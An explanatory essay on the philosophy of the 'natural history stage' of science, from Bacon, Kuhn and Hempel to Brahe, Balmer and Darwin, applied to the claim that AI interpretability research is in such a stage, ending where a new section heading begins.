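# The natural history stage of science and the claim that AI interpretability is in it

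## What a natural history stage of science is

A natural history stage is a period when a science mainly describes and classifies things, before it has a theory to explain them. Some AI researchers say that interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, is at this stage now. They say it has a growing number of careful accounts of particular cases but few general laws. A 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic compares the work to biology. Other researchers compare it to astronomy, where Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets before Johannes Kepler found the laws of their motion.

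These networks are mostly language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on text to predict what comes next, then train it further to be useful. Training sets the numbers, so developers have a working system whose inner steps they did not design. Interpretability researchers therefore examine the network's internal activity, meaning the values it computes between input and output. When a pattern in that activity seems to stand for one concept, such as a particular country, they call it a feature. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out part of a computation, as when a feature for a country helps to activate a feature for its capital. Interpretability is "mechanistic" when it seeks the steps of the computation in this way.

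The phrase "natural history stage" takes most of its meaning from Francis Bacon, who said science should be built on natural history, F. S. C. Northrop, who treated natural history as one stage of inquiry among others, and Thomas Kuhn, who doubted that it was quite science.

### Bacon's storehouse

Francis Bacon, an English philosopher and statesman, used "natural history" to mean an ordered collection of observations and experiments, made as material for later explanation. His short 1620 tract *Preparative Toward Natural and Experimental History*, also known as the *Parasceve*, divides the subject into nature in its ordinary course, nature gone astray (he called these cases "monsters"), and nature as human crafts alter it. He thought the crafts were the most useful source, because manipulating materials reveals more about them than leaving them alone. Much of the collection would therefore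 come from cooks, dyers and makers of gunpowder. The tract ends with a list of 130 histories still to be written, starting with the heavenly bodies and including honey, sleep, dyeing and jugglers.

Bacon also specified what to leave out. He excluded quotations from authors, learned controversies, superstitious tales and, more surprisingly, most of the detailed descriptions and pictures of species that filled the natural histories of his day. He compared the collection to timber stored for shipbuilding, which no one arranges to please the eye. He wanted entries chosen for their bearing on other things. For example, it doesn't matter at the table that crabs turn red when baked, but bricks do the same, and the two facts together might help an inquiry into redness. He asked collectors to give measurements where they could, explain how they had carried out any new and subtle experiment, flag doubtful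 reports, and expressly deny popular errors, such as the belief that garlic weakens a magnet. Bacon expected that, with such a collection, the investigation of all nature would be "the work of a few years".

Bacon used heat to illustrate the step from collection to explanation in *The New Organon* (*Novum Organum*), the larger work to which he attached the tract. He wanted to find heat's "form", meaning the law that constitutes heat in any material. The inquirer begins with a table of presence, which lists cases that share heat but may have nothing else in common. Bacon gave 27 kinds, including the sun's rays, lightning, quicklime sprinkled with water, bodies rubbed hard, and fresh horse dung.

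A table of absence follows. Cases without heat are endless, so Bacon included only those closely related to the hot ones. He paired moonlight with sunlight, and rotten wood, which shines at night but stays cold, with red-hot iron. Where he had no good negative case he said so, and often proposed an experiment, such as focusing moonlight through a burning glass onto a simple thermometer to see whether the water in it sinks. The table of degrees then records cases in which heat rises or falls. For example, animals grow hotter with exercise and fever, a fire when blown with bellows, and an anvil when hammered.

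Only now does induction begin, and it works by elimination. Some candidate property can be the form of heat only if it meets these conditions:

- it is present in every case where heat is present;
- it is absent from every case where heat is absent;
- it increases and decreases as heat does.

A single contrary case rules out a candidate. Boiling water is hot but does not shine, so light is not the form of heat. Hot iron warms other bodies without losing weight, so heat is not some hot substance mixed into a body. Fires deep underground are hot, so nothing found only in the heavens can be essential to heat.

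Motion was the candidate that survived. In what he called the First Vintage, Bacon concluded that heat is an expansive motion, held in check, in the smaller particles of a body. This is close to the modern view that heat is the motion of molecules, but Bacon's definition also included a tendency for heat to move upward, and in his tables he counted the sting of vinegar and the "burning" of a north wind among the instances to explain. He also reached his conclusion before finishing the exclusions, allowing himself an early guess because truth "will sooner come out from error than from confusion".

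That permission is at odds with Bacon's usual strictness about theory. He argued that the mind, left to itself, jumps from a few familiar cases to the most general principles and stops there. People who meet a contrary case then save the principle with "some frivolous distinction" when they should correct it. He called such conclusions anticipations of nature, and observed that people readily accept them because they rest on cases everyone knows. A large and varied collection was meant to slow this process. He wrote that the understanding needs weights, not wings, so that it climbs from particulars to modest generalisations, then to broader ones, and reaches the most general last. But he did not advocate collecting for its own sake. He compared people who merely collect to ants, and people who merely reason to spiders, which spin webs out of their own substance. His model was the bee, which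 gathers material and then digests it.

### Northrop's second stage

Northrop, an American philosopher who taught at Yale, treated the task Bacon described as one stage in a sequence. In *The Logic of the Sciences and the Humanities* (1947), he held that inquiry begins with a problem, which the inquirer must analyse to learn which facts bear on it. In the next stage, natural history, scientists observe, describe and classify those facts. In the last stage, deductively formulated theory, they posit entities and relations that nobody can directly observe, deduce consequences from them, and check the consequences against observation. Northrop thought Bacon's method was right for the natural history stage but wrong for the last. He also thought that a science that skipped the natural history stage would produce dogmatic and mostly worthless theory, a worry he shared with Bacon.

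Northrop's order differs importantly from Bacon's because his collectors already have a question and use it to choose which facts to gather, whereas Bacon's were to cover the whole of nature.

Northrop also argued that a science needs new concepts to move from this stage to explanation, and that collecting more observations will not provide them. He distinguished concepts by intuition from concepts by postulation. A concept by intuition takes its whole meaning from something a person can inspect, such as the yellow that one sees. A concept by postulation takes its meaning from the assumptions of a theory, such as the wavelength that physics assigns to yellow light. Northrop associated concepts by intuition with common sense and the "more purely inductive, natural history sciences", and concepts by postulation with mathematical physics. Looking at more yellow things will not produce the idea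 of a wavelength, so somebody has to propose it within a theory and then supply a rule that connects the number to the colour seen.

### Kuhn on early fact-gathering

Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, was less hopeful about the catalogue. In the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he asked what research looks like before a field has a paradigm. He first defined a paradigm as an achievement, such as Newton's work on optics, that is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. The word soon also came to cover the shared concepts and methods that go with such an achievement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn held that a field can normally sustain only one paradigm at a time, and that the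 paradigm defines the field.

In the pre-paradigm period, by contrast, several schools compete, and each writer has to build the subject again from its foundations. Kuhn's best case was electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. (In a postscript of 1969 he softened the contrast. The early schools do have paradigms of a kind, he now said, and what changes as a science matures is the kind of paradigm it has.)

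Kuhn argued that without a paradigm, all the facts that might bear on a subject look equally relevant. Researchers gather them almost at random, mostly from whatever is easily available, including the knowledge of crafts such as medicine and metalworking. He granted that many important sciences began this way, but he called the result a morass and hesitated to call the literature scientific.

One of his reasons was that Baconian histories of heat combined facts that later proved revealing, such as the heating that occurs when substances mix, with facts that would long remain too complicated for any theory, such as the warmth of dung heaps. They also include reports that nobody can now confirm, such as the claim that surrounding cold makes a body hotter. Their omissions were just as harmful. Early writers on electricity described at length how a rubbed glass rod attracts chaff, but almost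 none mentioned that the chaff then bounces off, because the bounce looked merely mechanical to them. It was caused by electrical repulsion, but without a theory they had no reason to record it.

Kuhn concluded that facts gathered with so little guidance only very occasionally give rise to a first paradigm. The history of heat is consistent with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn placed the transformation of what he called the "Baconian sciences", which included heat, electricity, magnetism and chemistry, around 1800, some 180 years after Bacon promised quick results. Kuhn also doubted whether anyone can collect facts without a theory in the first place.

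### Physics and stamp collecting

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, is credited with a blunter verdict on description: "All science is either physics or stamp collecting." The evidence that he said it is thin. Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2015) found the remark in none of his writings or interviews. The earliest record is in *The Social Function of Science* (1939), published two years after Rutherford's death, in which the physicist J. D. Bernal wrote that he "used to divide science into physics and stamp collecting". Bernal did not put the remark in quotation marks. Today in Science History could trace the familiar wording only to a 1962 book, but it appears in the *New Zealand Science Review* in 1952, attributed to an unnamed person overheard after one of Rutherford's lectures. The later versions may well all derive from Bernal's.

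The joke assumes that physical theory is the only thing in science that matters and that a taxonomist merely samples examples that could have been otherwise, according to Evolving Thoughts' *Physicists undertake stamp-collecting* (2008). On this view, describing another species is like adding a stamp to an album, which fills a gap but explains nothing. The joke ignores Bacon's earlier distinction between a history compiled for its own sake and one compiled as material for explanation. Its division between physics and the other sciences is also doubtful, since physicists have had to collect piles of seemingly pointless data themselves, as Chemistry World's *Mapping a spectrum of developments* points out.

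The physicist Chad Orzel goes further and calls stamp collecting an essential step towards understanding, with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as his best illustration. Darwin's book shows that a large body of description can lead to a theory, but we can't tell from it how often this happens, because people rarely write about the collections that never led to one.

### Three claims in one phrase

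Saying that a field is in its natural history stage can mean several things, so people who agree on the phrase may agree on very little. The descriptive claim is that the field's main results are records of particular cases rather than laws. One can check this by reading what the field publishes. The pre-theoretical claim is that the field has no accepted theory for deciding what is worth recording. Checking this requires knowing how researchers choose what to look at, which may not be clear from their results. The developmental claim is that the records now being collected will lead to a theory. This is a forecast, and when it is made, people can support it only by arguing from how other sciences turned out.

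Bacon was very confident that collecting facts would lead to theory, and he asked collectors to keep theory out of their work as a matter of discipline. Northrop's natural history stage is descriptive, but a problem already guides the collecting, so the stage is pre-theoretical only in a weak sense. Kuhn thought early fact-gathering was descriptive and had no guiding theory, and for that reason he doubted that it would often produce one.

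The Human Genome Project shows that the descriptive claim can be true of a science when the pre-theoretical claim is false. Between 1990 and 2003, an international group of laboratories worked out the order of most of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. The result was a record of one species, as purely descriptive as anything in Bacon's catalogue. But biologists already had a theory to guide the work. They had known since the 1960s that DNA carries hereditary information and how its letters, read in threes, specify the building blocks of proteins, so they knew exactly what to record.

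## Whether facts can be gathered before theory

Unlike the biologists who sequenced human DNA, Bacon's collectors were to work without a theory. The case for collecting first rests on three premises:

- people can observe and record facts without a theory;
- collecting widely, before anyone has a theory to defend, guards against bias;
- theory then grows out of the collection.

### Whether anyone can simply observe

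Charles Darwin thought the advice to collect facts and leave theory alone was foolish. In September 1861 Edwin Lankester, a professor of natural history, had regretted in public that Darwin did not publish his facts by themselves. Darwin, in *To Henry Fawcett*, a letter to the economist who had defended him, recalled that thirty years earlier people had said the same to geologists. Someone had remarked then that a man might as well go into a gravel pit, count the pebbles and describe their colours. Darwin added that an observation is useful only if it is "for or against some view". (His autobiography is less consistent. He wrote there that he began his work on species in 1837 on "true Baconian principles", without any theory, but his notebooks from that year are already full of speculation about how species change.)

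Darwin complained that counting pebbles is pointless, while the philosopher Karl Popper argued that observing without any theory is impossible. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) described a lecture in Vienna at which he told physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He argued that an observer has to choose an object and describe it in words that group similar things together, and that things are similar only from some point of view. A hungry animal, for example, divides its surroundings into what it can eat and what it can't, while a fleeing one looks for escape routes and hiding places.

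Popper granted that observations come before any particular hypothesis. But he held that an earlier hypothesis came before those observations, and so on back to inborn expectations, such as a baby's expectation of being fed. If such an expectation counts as a theory, then every science has always had one, and we can't use his argument to decide whether a field has an accepted theory of its subject.

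Carl Hempel made a more specific and stronger objection in *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of a 1966 textbook. He criticised the economist A. B. Wolfe's account of an ideal scientist, who records all the facts without guessing which matter, then classifies them, and only then generalises. Hempel called this view narrow inductivism. He pointed out that the recording would never end, because it would have to include the shape and weight of every grain of sand. Collecting only the facts relevant to a problem, as Northrop proposed, doesn't help either, because a problem doesn't determine which facts are relevant.

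Hempel's example was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who in the 1840s tried to find out why childbed fever killed many more women in one maternity division of the Vienna General Hospital than in the one next to it. One suggestion was that a priest frightened the patients when he walked through the wards to give the last sacrament, behind an attendant ringing a bell. To check this, Semmelweis had to know what happened when the priest came quietly by another route, which turned out to make no difference. Later he suspected that doctors were carrying matter from autopsies on their hands. To check that, he had to know what happened when doctors washed their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths fell when they did. He was working on the same problem throughout, but he needed different data to test each guess.

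This is convincing about the experiments, but Semmelweis had a problem to investigate only because the hospital had been counting deaths. In 1846 the fever killed 11.4% of the mothers in his division and 2.7% in the other. Nobody had compiled those figures to test whether dirty hands caused the fever, yet they were relevant to every explanation he considered. Hempel allowed for this kind of collecting, saying that census officials, for instance, no doubt try to record data that might be needed to test future hypotheses. He also noted that social scientists who use census data are sometimes disappointed because the variable they care about is missing.

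### Experiments that explore

Popper and Hempel both wrote mainly about experiments that test a hypothesis. In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the historian Friedrich Steinle argued that a wide range of experimental work lies between testing theories and "mindless fumbling about with an apparatus". This range includes exploratory experiments, in which researchers systematically vary conditions to find regularities, without testing a specific theory. His earlier paper *Entering New Fields* (1997) describes such experiments as typical of periods when researchers have no theory, or even lack the concepts to state one.

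Charles Du Fay, a French chemist, worked in this way on electricity in the 1730s. People knew that some materials attract light objects when rubbed, and they kept lists of which did and which did not. Du Fay tried everything he could get hold of, heating each sample before he rubbed it. In *A Letter from Mons. Du Fay*, written for the Royal Society in December 1733, he reported that everything became electric except metals, liquids and materials that soften with heat.

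He also found a rule for repulsion, which Kuhn's early electricians had hardly thought worth recording. An electrified body attracts unelectrified things, electrifies them when they come near or touch it, and then repels them. For example, a rubbed glass tube attracts a piece of gold leaf and at once repels it. If the leaf then lands on something else, it loses its electricity and the tube attracts it again.

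Du Fay found an exception to the rule. While he kept a piece of gold leaf floating above the glass tube, he brought other electrified objects near the leaf. Glass repelled it too, but copal, a hard resin, attracted it, which baffled him. After trying many more materials, he concluded that there are two kinds of electricity. He called the kind in glass, wool and hair vitreous, and the kind in amber, silk and paper resinous. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract each other.

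No theory had led Du Fay to look for two electricities, and he didn't propose a hidden cause for them. But he did test hypotheses along the way. The English experimenter Stephen Gray had written that electrical attraction depends on colour. Du Fay hung up nine silk ribbons of different colours, and the electrified tube attracted the black one first and the red one last. The difference disappeared when he wetted the ribbons, and shining coloured light from a prism on white gauze didn't change its attraction, so he attributed the difference to the dyes. The historian Bycroft argues that Du Fay valued strange phenomena partly because they helped him correct and confirm hypotheses.

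Sometimes researchers lack even the words for what they see. In July 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current moves a compass needle. Others easily repeated the experiment, but at first the effect did not seem to fit the familiar ideas of attraction and repulsion. According to Steinle, early reports often took half a page to describe where the battery, wire and needle were, and researchers could not generalise from them. Popper was right that description depends on concepts, but in this case researchers made the concepts while they were experimenting. The facts also did not determine which concepts to adopt. By the end of 1821 André-Marie Ampère in Paris and Michael Faraday in London had built incompatible sets of concepts on the same discovery.

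Philosophers who write about exploratory experiments now mostly accept that theory can guide them. In *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, Colaço discusses Laura Franklin-Hall's distinction between background theory, which applies to a whole class of systems, and local theory, which is about the particular system under study. In research on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, an account of how neurons signal is background theory, and a model of the basal ganglia is local theory. Franklin-Hall held that exploratory experiments rely on background theory but have no local theory to direct them, and Kenneth Waters took a similar view. Colaço thinks this is still too strict, because researchers who stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses may use a model of the system to plan the experiment without wanting to test the model.

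On this account, theory can inform how facts are collected even when nobody is collecting them to test a theory. The philosopher Jutta Schickore has objected that the idea of exploratory experiments is too unspecific, since it doesn't explain how exploring produces knowledge differently from testing. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, answer that no particular procedure makes an experiment exploratory. They look instead at its aims and context, which affect the risks of error researchers are willing to take.

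### Whether collecting first prevents bias

Bacon wanted to hold theory back because people tend to see what they expect. Popper agreed that they do, remarking that before William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood, most people who dissected hearts observed the wrong things because they expected to see them. But telling people to have no theory doesn't remove their expectations. The early writers who left out the bouncing chaff were relying on an unstated assumption, not defending a theory of electricity. An unstated assumption is harder to correct than a stated hypothesis because nobody thinks of testing it.

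Hempel's safeguard was to let scientists guess freely but accept a guess only after it had passed severe checks. Exploratory work can have its own safeguards. The Belgian biologist Jean Brachet, who studied where nucleic acids such as DNA occur in cells, used several techniques and checked them against one another. According to Beauchemin and Staley, the philosopher Richard Burian argued that these cross-checks allowed Brachet to locate nucleic acids without depending on any theory of what they do.

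Collecting more facts than one's own theory requires does help in one respect, because other people can use them against that theory, as happened to Tycho Brahe.

### Brahe's observations and Kepler's laws

Brahe was a Danish nobleman who measured the positions of stars and planets for decades, without a telescope, until his death in 1601. Verbunt and van Gent (2010), in *Three editions of the Star Catalogue of Tycho Brahe*, compared his catalogue of 1,004 stars with modern satellite measurements and found typical errors of about 2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), or about a fifteenth of the full Moon's width. About 15% of the entries were off by more than 10 arcminutes, probably through mistakes in computing or copying. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) puts his errors at roughly a twentieth of his predecessors' and cites a judgement that he measured planets better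 than stars. He also observed the planets all along their paths, whereas earlier astronomers had mostly observed them at a few special positions.

Brahe had his own theory, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth. He hoped that Johannes Kepler, who joined him in 1600, would use the observations to support it, according to *The recension of the Kepler laws in England* (2010). Kepler agreed with Copernicus that the Earth goes round the Sun.

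*Brahe and Kepler* reprints an extract in which Kepler reported that the tables then in use had misplaced Mars by almost five degrees in 1593. His first good model put Mars on a circle, with the Sun a little to one side of the centre. On the other side was the equant, a point from which Mars would seem to move at a constant rate. He got the direction of Mars very nearly right by adjusting how far the Sun and the equant lay from the centre, but the model gave the wrong distances from the Sun, as *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* explains. To correct these, he put the Sun and the equant equally far from the centre, but then the calculated direction was off by up to 8 arcminutes.

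Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer whose methods Kepler was using, claimed an accuracy of only 10 arcminutes and could have ignored the difference. Kepler trusted Brahe's measurements and gave up the model. In a passage quoted on the website Kepler's Discovery, he credited this discrepancy with opening the way to "the reformation of all of astronomy". His *Astronomia Nova* of 1609 sets out the two laws he eventually reached. Mars moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

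In 1619 Kepler published a third law, that the square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. If we measure time in Earth years and distance in multiples of the Earth's distance, the square and the cube should be equal for every planet. Mars takes 1.881 years and is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The square of 1.881 is 3.54, and so is the cube of 1.524. Kepler's laws still only described the motion. Isaac Newton explained them in 1687 by deriving them from his laws of motion and gravitation.

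This is good evidence that a collection of facts can lead to laws and then to a theory, but poor evidence that the facts can be collected without a theory. *The Copernican Revolution*, an earlier book by Kuhn, rates Brahe above Copernicus for technical proficiency and describes him as a relatively traditional theorist. Brahe also didn't have to work out what to record. Ptolemy, Copernicus and Brahe disagreed about what goes round what, but astronomers used all three systems to calculate a planet's position in the sky at a given time, which they had been measuring for well over a thousand years. Astronomers in Brahe's time therefore knew that the laws they lacked would be about the positions of planets. This makes a Tycho stage, the period of observation before anyone finds the laws, different from Kuhn's pre-paradigm period, when researchers can't agree on which facts matter.

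### Balmer's formula

Spectral lines come closer to being a collection without a theory. A hot, thin gas gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which a prism spreads out into separate bright lines. From the 1860s chemists used these lines to identify elements, so they had a practical reason to measure them carefully. Nobody knew why an element had the lines it had. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the four visible lines of hydrogen:

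wavelength = 364.56 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4), where n is 3, 4, 5 or 6.

With n = 3 the fraction is 9/5 and the wavelength is 656.21 nanometres. With n = 4 it is 16/12, which gives 486.08. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured 656.21 and 486.07.

Balmer had no physical reason for his formula. His work resembles a case in which Hempel thought a mechanical procedure could produce a hypothesis. Someone measures the length of a copper rod at several temperatures and draws a curve through the points. The resulting hypothesis contains only terms already in the data, but the person must first assume that length depends on temperature alone. The same procedure would fail for the volume of a gas, which also depends on pressure.

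Niels Bohr's explanation of 1913 needed ideas that nobody could have read off a table of wavelengths. He supposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, which he numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with its own energy. The atom gives off light when the electron drops to a lower orbit, and the energy lost determines the wavelength. In Balmer's formula, n is the number of the orbit where the electron starts, and the 4 is the square of 2, the number of the orbit where it ends. Bohr also calculated the constant in the formula from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, coming within about 6% of the measured value.

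Bohr had been working on the atom for months before a colleague pointed him to Balmer's formula. His main ideas, the nucleus and the quantum, came from Rutherford and Max Planck, and the spectral measurements gave him something exact to explain.

### Classification before Darwin

Darwin similarly took the classification of living things, and even the concept of a species, from people who had no idea of evolution. Carl Linnaeus and other eighteenth-century naturalists had sorted living things into groups within groups, with species inside genera and genera inside orders. Linnaeus believed he was describing God's creation. Darwin explained the pattern by common descent. Species with a recent common ancestor share more features than species with a remote one, so the groups nest like the branches of a family tree.

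But the theory also changed which specimens seemed worth attention. The editors of Darwin's letter to Fawcett mention Hermann Trautschold, a naturalist in Moscow, who had known for several years that the Jurassic rocks nearby contained many transitional fossils. He attached no value to them until he read *On the Origin of Species* in German.

### Productive and barren collections

Bacon's own collection was much less fruitful. *Sylva Sylvarum*, which his chaplain published soon after Bacon died in 1626, has a thousand numbered entries on subjects such as sounds, the growth of plants and a cure for warts. Many come from older books, a source Bacon had told other collectors to avoid. The book was popular for the rest of the century, but no theory seems to have come out of it.

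Unlike Brahe's records, the entries are hard to compare. Every position of Mars is the same kind of measurement, so Kepler could check one model against many of them, and they were accurate enough to expose a wrong model. Nobody could check one model against both a remark about warts and a remark about bells. The productive collections also concerned unusually simple things. Mars moves almost entirely under the pull of the Sun, and hydrogen has a single electron. Spectroscopists carefully measured the thousands of lines of iron too, but nobody found a formula like Balmer's for them.

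Even precise, comparable measurements of something simple may not be enough. In the eighteenth century the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode promoted a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. The rule was to add 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then divide by 10. The results, in multiples of the Earth's distance, were close to the distances of the known planets, but no planet was known at 2.8. Uranus, discovered in 1781, is at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6. In 1801 an astronomer found the dwarf planet Ceres near 2.8. The rule must then have looked at least as promising as Balmer's formula did in 1885. But Neptune, discovered later, is at 30.1, where the rule gives 38.8. No accepted theory explains the rule, and many astronomers think it is a coincidence.

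Brahe, Balmer and Linnaeus feature in this argument because a theory followed their work. Whatever their collections have in common may be just as common among collections that led to no theory. The philosopher Joseph Pitt doubted that historical cases can teach us about scientific method unless we bring philosophical commitments to them. Burian replied in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* that such cases can illustrate styles of work that standard philosophical accounts handle badly. This is a fair defence of the work on exploratory experiments, since one well-documented case is enough to show that people experiment in this way. But a few successes can't establish that collecting leads to theory, because that claim is about how often it happens.

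To estimate the rate, a historian would have to list collections from the time people began them, including the forgotten ones, and follow them forward. The historian would also have to decide how long to wait for an explanation. Balmer's formula, for example, was still unexplained in 1912, 27 years after its publication.

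## Interpretability as descriptive biology

Interpretability researchers began collecting observations only recently, so nobody can yet say whether these will lead to a theory. But we can already examine what they record and how far they can trust it.

### Treating a network like an organism

The comparison with biology goes back at least to *Zoom In* (2020), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI. They observed that new sciences have often begun when an instrument let people see in finer detail, as microscopes revealed cells and led to cell biology. They proposed studying a neural network much as a biologist studies an organism. Statements about a whole network are hard to get right, so they concentrated on small circuits in networks that recognise images. For example, they reported that these networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine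 the two. Each such claim covers very little of the network, but it can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its connections.

Olah and his colleagues also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If so, researchers can learn something about other networks by describing one, much as a biologist can learn about other frogs by dissecting one.

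*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper compared training with evolution, since a simple training algorithm produces complicated mechanisms, as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. It also compared the researchers' tools with microscopes, and features with cells.

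"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" warns against taking its comparison of features to cells too literally, because cells are well defined, while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as tools improve. This is a serious difference for anyone building a collection of features, because two teams with different tools may divide the same activity into different features, whereas two people with different microscopes can agree on how many cells they see.

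Organisms keep traits from their evolutionary past that they no longer use, and a neural network may keep unused structures from earlier in training. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, in an interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra, that structures that seem important in a trained language model may be vestigial. A researcher who studies only the finished model could mistake an unused structure for a working one.

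Lindsey and colleagues called interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions" (the researcher Lee Sharkey denies that it is pre-paradigmatic). They expected case studies like theirs to be essential to its progress, "just as descriptive science has proven essential to many conceptual breakthroughs in biology". They were making the descriptive, pre-theoretical and developmental claims. Their paper contains much evidence about the first two. For the developmental claim they offered only the analogy with biology, which considers only descriptive work that led to breakthroughs.

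### Tracing one answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, while other layers work on each position separately, using many small units called neurons. Researchers can read the value of every neuron, but a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so the raw values are hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, set out a way round this:

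1. The researchers train a replacement model, in which features take over the work of the neurons. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many stand for something recognisable. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.
2. They run a prompt through the replacement model. It doesn't match the original exactly, so they add error terms for whatever it misses. They also copy the original's attention patterns, without explaining them.
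3. They calculate how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output, then remove the weak influences. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand, putting all the Texas features together, for example.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or activate a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

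The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model and so gives only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured these effects. They gave most weight to changes in the model's output, because some changes in other features follow automatically from how they intervened.

Their introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph showed a two-step route, in which Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". It also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

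When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features that represented California. In the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, and a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce the capital of California. Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention.

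When writing a rhyming couplet, the model followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. In 25 other poems they activated a different word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They called this planning, though they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

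The rhyme study resembles the exploratory experiments that Steinle described, since the researchers did not set out to test a theory of how models write verse. They wanted a tool for looking at the model with as few assumptions as possible. But the tool relies on the assumption that a model's computation breaks down into features, only a few of which are active at once. In Franklin-Hall's terms, the researchers had a background theory about networks in general but no local theory about couplets. So this work is only partly pre-theoretical, because the assumption about features determines what form a record should take but not which prompts are worth recording.

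### A collection of successes

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that their examples are selected successes. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model does. One gap is that their method copies the model's attention patterns, so the graphs cannot show what changes them. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small", an important step seemed to work by changing where attention went.

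"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its cases as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Reporting only the successful cases does little to weaken this kind of claim. If replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with California changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento even once, then the model can use an intermediate step, even if the method failed on many other prompts. But the cases can't show how often models reason in steps or plan ahead, because the sample is biased towards mechanisms the tool detects easily.

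The descriptive claim fits the paper well, though not perfectly. Some features were active in very different settings. One was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation or the end time in a table of astronomical measurements, because these predictions required the same sum. The researchers also listed patterns that recurred across many graphs. For instance, features for being unable to answer seem to be on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. These are the modest generalisations that Bacon wanted collectors to reach next, although they come mostly from a single model.

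The most consistent finding was that the model's workings are complicated even when the task is simple. Jack Lindsey, the paper's first author, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team was turning to safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

### When a pattern is too detailed to be noise

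A collection of selected cases needs a standard for deciding which observations to believe. Olah and Jermyn proposed one in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argued that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. Biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. Researchers trained in mature fields may want numbers too early and carefully measure something that doesn't correspond to the property they care about.

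Their standard illustration was Anscombe's quartet, four sets of data that have the same averages, spread and correlation but look very different when plotted. They also reported that summary statistics had made a change to their own method for finding features look promising, and that they discovered the mistake only when they inspected the features.

They added that a single number is most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses. In a young field, the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone yet. For example, a physicist trying to explain why the Sun shines in the 1800s could not have considered nuclear reactions.

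In place of statistical significance, they offered the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object, even if nobody understands what. Their main example was Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. The cells would be real even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. If this is right, it answers much of the worry about selected cases.

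Another of their examples, the discovery of spectral lines, doesn't fit the history. They wrote that it was a qualitative result that only really became quantitative with Bohr. But Balmer's formula of 1885 described the lines quantitatively before anyone could explain them, and Bohr needed the numbers to test his explanation. The example supports careful measurement before theory at least as well as it supports qualitative work.

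Olah and Jermyn themselves identified the main weakness of their standard, which is that a real pattern may come from somewhere other than the network. Some methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced a network produce strikingly detailed images, but most of the detail comes from the picture itself. Researchers therefore have to rule out every other source, including the input, before they attribute a pattern to the network.

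### Structure that training did not put there

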